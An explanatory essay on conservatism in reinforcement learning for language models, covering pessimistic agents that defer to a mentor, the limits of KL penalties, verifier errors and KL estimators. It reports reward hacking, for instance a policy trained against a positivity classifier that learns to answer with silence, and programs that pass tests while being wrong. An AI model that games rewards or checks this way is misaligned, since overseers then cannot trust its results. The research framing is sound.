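Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked how an agent could avoid disasters that nobody has thought to describe. Their idealized agent takes a long series of actions, and it can hand any of them over to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent has many world-models, meaning hypotheses about which observations and rewards follow from its actions. It updates their probabilities with every observation.
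2. It keeps the most probable world-models until they cover a share $\eta$ of the total probability, such as 95%. (The paper writes this share as β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.)
3. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of these world-models. That reward is the plan's pessimistic value.
4. It randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its beliefs, and computes how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would beat the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

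The main theorem covers any event $E$ that a program can recognize within set limits on time and memory, even if the designers never wrote that program. The probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\eta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model. The proof adds a variant of the true world, identical until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. $c_E$ is the variant's initial probability divided by $w$. The two make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no observation before then can count against the variant. If $\eta$ is high enough, the variant stays among the world-models in step 2, and any plan that causes $E$ right away has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

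The required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E=0.01$ and $w=0.1$, $\eta$ must be at least 0.99999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising $w$ by letting the mentor act alone for a while first.

The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half of the time, so pessimism doesn't limit it to imitating the mentor. But these results describe behavior in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to get there. The agent is also impossible to compute except with very simple world-models.

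The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, which is the more serious drawback for someone worried about novel correct answers. If $E$ is the first use of a new proof technique, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never use the technique unless the mentor does so first. The protection also ends once the event has happened, so after the mentor makes a mistake once, the theorem no longer protects against that kind of mistake.

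### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

In RLHF, caution usually comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model that learned largely by predicting human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in unfamiliar situations, a policy close to such an imitator may not be close to the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator has seen nothing like the situation and gives the action a probability of 0.1%. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

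Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could predict the person's actions and halves a program's initial weight for each additional bit of length. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted the person well so far.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
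3. The data can't distinguish the two programs. If the second is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight stays at $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first one's.
4. Once the event happens, the optimized policy can follow the second program. The switch adds at most about $0.69\,\Delta$ to the KL divergence, no matter how long the new behavior lasts.

At $\Delta=30$, the second program's weight is about a billion times smaller, but the switch adds only about 21. More training data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

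The 2020 proof also uses a hypothesis that differs from the truth only after something unprecedented happens. The agent in that proof assumes the worst about the hypothesis and acts cautiously, while the imitator here gives the hypothesis some probability, which the optimized policy exploits.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A policy trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher, while Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. The reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers set a fixed limit on each conversation's total KL divergence instead of using a penalty.

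With a KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The policy used most of its KL allowance in the first few replies. After that, staying silent added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral predicts that a silent exchange will stay silent. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the unoptimized model's conversations better than the policy's in 89% of comparisons at a limit of 20 and 85% at a limit of 10.

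A divergence of 10 lets a policy always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a friendly student with silence, so the policy is probably further from people than from Mixtral. They found that silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same limit. A small divergence per token can therefore add up to a large change in behavior, so developers should track the total.

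The experiment is only a partial test of the theorem. The reward was deliberately crude, and the theorem concerns behavior that is simple because it earns a high reward, which is not why silence was simple. But the experiment supports the claim that a policy can easily switch a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Here is an example with three models and two actions:

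| Situation | Probability of action A in each model | Imitator takes A | Imitator takes B | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90%, 85%, 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| New | 90%, 50%, 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so it gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. Any policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the person, so limiting its distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the person.

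Requests for help become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many of them. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ would meet this condition and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because it might miss a plausible model. Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensemble members share errors supports this concern. The replacement also excludes every correct answer that the trusted people would never have given, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this could limit systems more capable than people.

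### Restricting novelty without gaining safety

The KL penalty can therefore allow bad behavior and block good behavior at the same time, because it depends on how improbable an answer is, not how harmful. Suppose a correct proof needs 30 unusual steps, and the reference model takes each one with probability 10% given the steps before it. A policy that always writes this proof has a divergence of $30\ln 10\approx69$ from the reference model. A limit of 20 would rule out this policy but still allow the silent teacher. Lowering the limit enough to rule out the silent teacher would exclude the proof by an even wider margin.

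An automatic check that is nearly right has a similar problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, such as programs that pass all the tests and fail on other inputs. Suppose it accepts 50% of answers at first, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 70%, and 40% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 50% to 70%, while the share of correct answers has fallen from 45% to 42%.

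Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training record can be guaranteed to make such errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer. If two programs both pass the tests but only one is right, swapping which one is right would leave the training record unchanged. An update that suppresses the wrong program in one case would therefore suppress the right one in the other. A KL penalty can't avoid this because it adds no information about correctness.

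The theorem concerns guarantees, but developers often know more than the record contains. For example, they know that a program that only prints the expected outputs is cheating. Audits can supply the missing information systematically. Moya and colleagues had a trusted source label some of the accepted answers and used the labels to correct the training updates. In tests with bandits and a language model, the correction reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. It has to be strong enough to outweigh the checker's push toward the errors.

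### The KL penalty when rewards are checkable

Many recipes for checkable rewards have dropped the KL penalty. DAPO, an influential 2025 recipe, removed it, and *UloRL* (2025) followed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also omits it and describes this as the norm among recent large open systems. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses no KL penalty for any of its specialized models, and *HybridResearcher* (2026) turns it off when training research agents.

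This makes sense with an exact checker, because then there are no overrated answers for the penalty to hold back. But a checker may be exact about only part of an answer. *Euston* (2026) trained a model to judge mathematical statements and rewarded it only for the correct final label, true or false. The model couldn't earn reward by misleading a judge, but a worthless argument followed by a guess would still earn the full reward about half of the time. The training kept a weak penalty, with β = 0.001. The paper notes that such a low value gives the policy a lot of freedom, so it is essential to measure the policy's general abilities afterward.

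Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that dropping the penalty is risky when a reward model or a judge supplies the reward. They suggest penalizing the size of the training gradient instead, on the theory that exploitable errors are often narrow peaks in the reward. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty and prevented the policy from exploiting a judge on math problems. The gradient penalty doesn't directly penalize distance from the reference model, which should help novel answers. But the theory assumes that similar answers have similar true quality, and in mathematics one changed symbol can ruin a proof. The method also doesn't protect against broad errors.

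Other recipes, such as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), keep the KL penalty in the training objective. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

*Scaling Up RL* uses the same tiny value. It argues that dropping the penalty suits models with no earlier fine-tuning, but its starting model could already reason. It also resets the reference model to a recent copy of the policy when progress stalls or validation scores fall. The trained model gained 14.7% on math, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles over its starting point. Most resets coincided with other changes, such as new data or more samples per prompt. The clearest evidence for resetting comes from the second stage, where scores kept improving after a reset with an otherwise unchanged setup. The optimizer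 was restarted too, so the new reference model may not explain all of the improvement.

A penalty this small can't be protecting against overrated answers. At β = 0.0001, a reward advantage of just 0.01 multiplies an answer's relative probability under the KL target by $e^{100}$. Its benefit must come from steadier training. Resets loosen the limit further. If each round reached its target, $m$ rounds at the same β would produce

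$$\pi_m(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{m\,\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the target of a single round at $\beta/m$. A developer who resets the reference model should therefore measure the distance from the original model as well as from the latest copy.

### What the penalty actually computes

Some of the disagreement between recipes may come from their code. A program can't sum over every possible answer to get the exact KL divergence, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. With $\rho$ as the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, they are

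$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

Both give the right divergence on average. But a developer can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly, and this choice changes the updates:

| Estimator | Where it goes | Average effect on the updates | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | The intended KL penalty | Stable |
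| $K_1$ | Loss | None, only added noise | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Wrong direction | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ | Loss | Resembles a forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |

The second row matters most for safety, because a developer could set a high β and still have no KL penalty. The last row is the version that GRPO made popular.

Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems at β = 0.05. Using $K_1$ in the reward instead of $K_3$ in the loss improved scores by an average of 6% on math and 19% on college science questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the improvements were 16% and 4%. Lower values of β gave better results throughout, and in a separate test on predicting what programs do, training without a KL penalty did best.

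The results were different when training was highly asynchronous, meaning that the sampled answers came from a version of the policy many updates old. Training became unstable without a KL penalty, but a penalty of β = 0.005 prevented this in both stable configurations in the table. *K2-Horizon* trains some models fully asynchronously without a KL penalty, and instead adjusts each token's update for the difference between the old and current policies. None of these comparisons measured whether rare correct answers survived, so a higher average score under a weak penalty doesn't show whether they did.

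### Four stages, four decisions

A developer can set different levels of caution for sampling answers from the policy in training, updating the policy, selecting an answer for a user, and letting an agent act in the world.

Sampling is the safest place to explore, as long as the samples are only text. A bad answer that nobody reads or reinforces only uses some computing time, and a novel correct answer has to be sampled before anyone can check it. Agents, however, can act while they sample. *DeepSeek-V3.2* trained on about 50,000 search tasks that used real web search services, so some of its sampling reached outside the lab. *Scaling Up RL* sandboxes the code its model writes. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), the same server runs a personal agent and trains it after every 16 samples, so an exploratory answer can go straight to a user. During training, such a system also needs the safeguards that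 apply to use and action.

The argument about speed is strongest at the update, because repeated updates turn a small scoring error into consistent behavior. The argument for exploration supports labeling novel answers at this stage, but not rewarding them unchecked. A developer can act on both arguments by sampling widely and reinforcing a novel answer only after it passes a check. The developer can leave unchecked novel answers out of the update, including the group average in GRPO. This doesn't directly make them less likely, as a penalty would, but they may still become less likely as other answers are reinforced.

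When the system selects an answer for a user, the value of the familiar answer matters most. A strong penalty makes sense for a question about drug doses but little sense for a request for unusual research ideas. A badly set penalty is also easy to correct at this stage. The system can show a familiar and a novel answer side by side and say which one it has checked.

Permanent harm is mainly a concern when an agent acts. Both theorems about unprecedented events concern this setting, and asking for help is most useful here. The check has to come before the action, since a later label can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file. Developers can often make an action reversible by having the agent work on a copy of a database or by delaying a payment for a day. That permits much more exploration than a better uncertainty estimate would.

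The table combines these considerations. A check counts as cheap only if it is also reliable for novel answers.

| | Cheap check | Expensive check | No reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm is easy to undo** (a draft, a proof attempt, code in a sandbox) | Explore widely and check everything. No uncertainty penalty is needed. | Explore when sampling, and check the novel answers that could win. Use a moderate penalty for the rest. | Keep a penalty and test it for lost correct answers. Offer several answers where possible. |
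| **Harm is hard to undo** (a payment, a deletion, a medical dose) | Explore in a sandbox, and act only after the check succeeds. | Use the familiar option by default, and have a person approve any novel one. | Don't try the novel option. Ask for help, do nothing, or first make the action reversible. |
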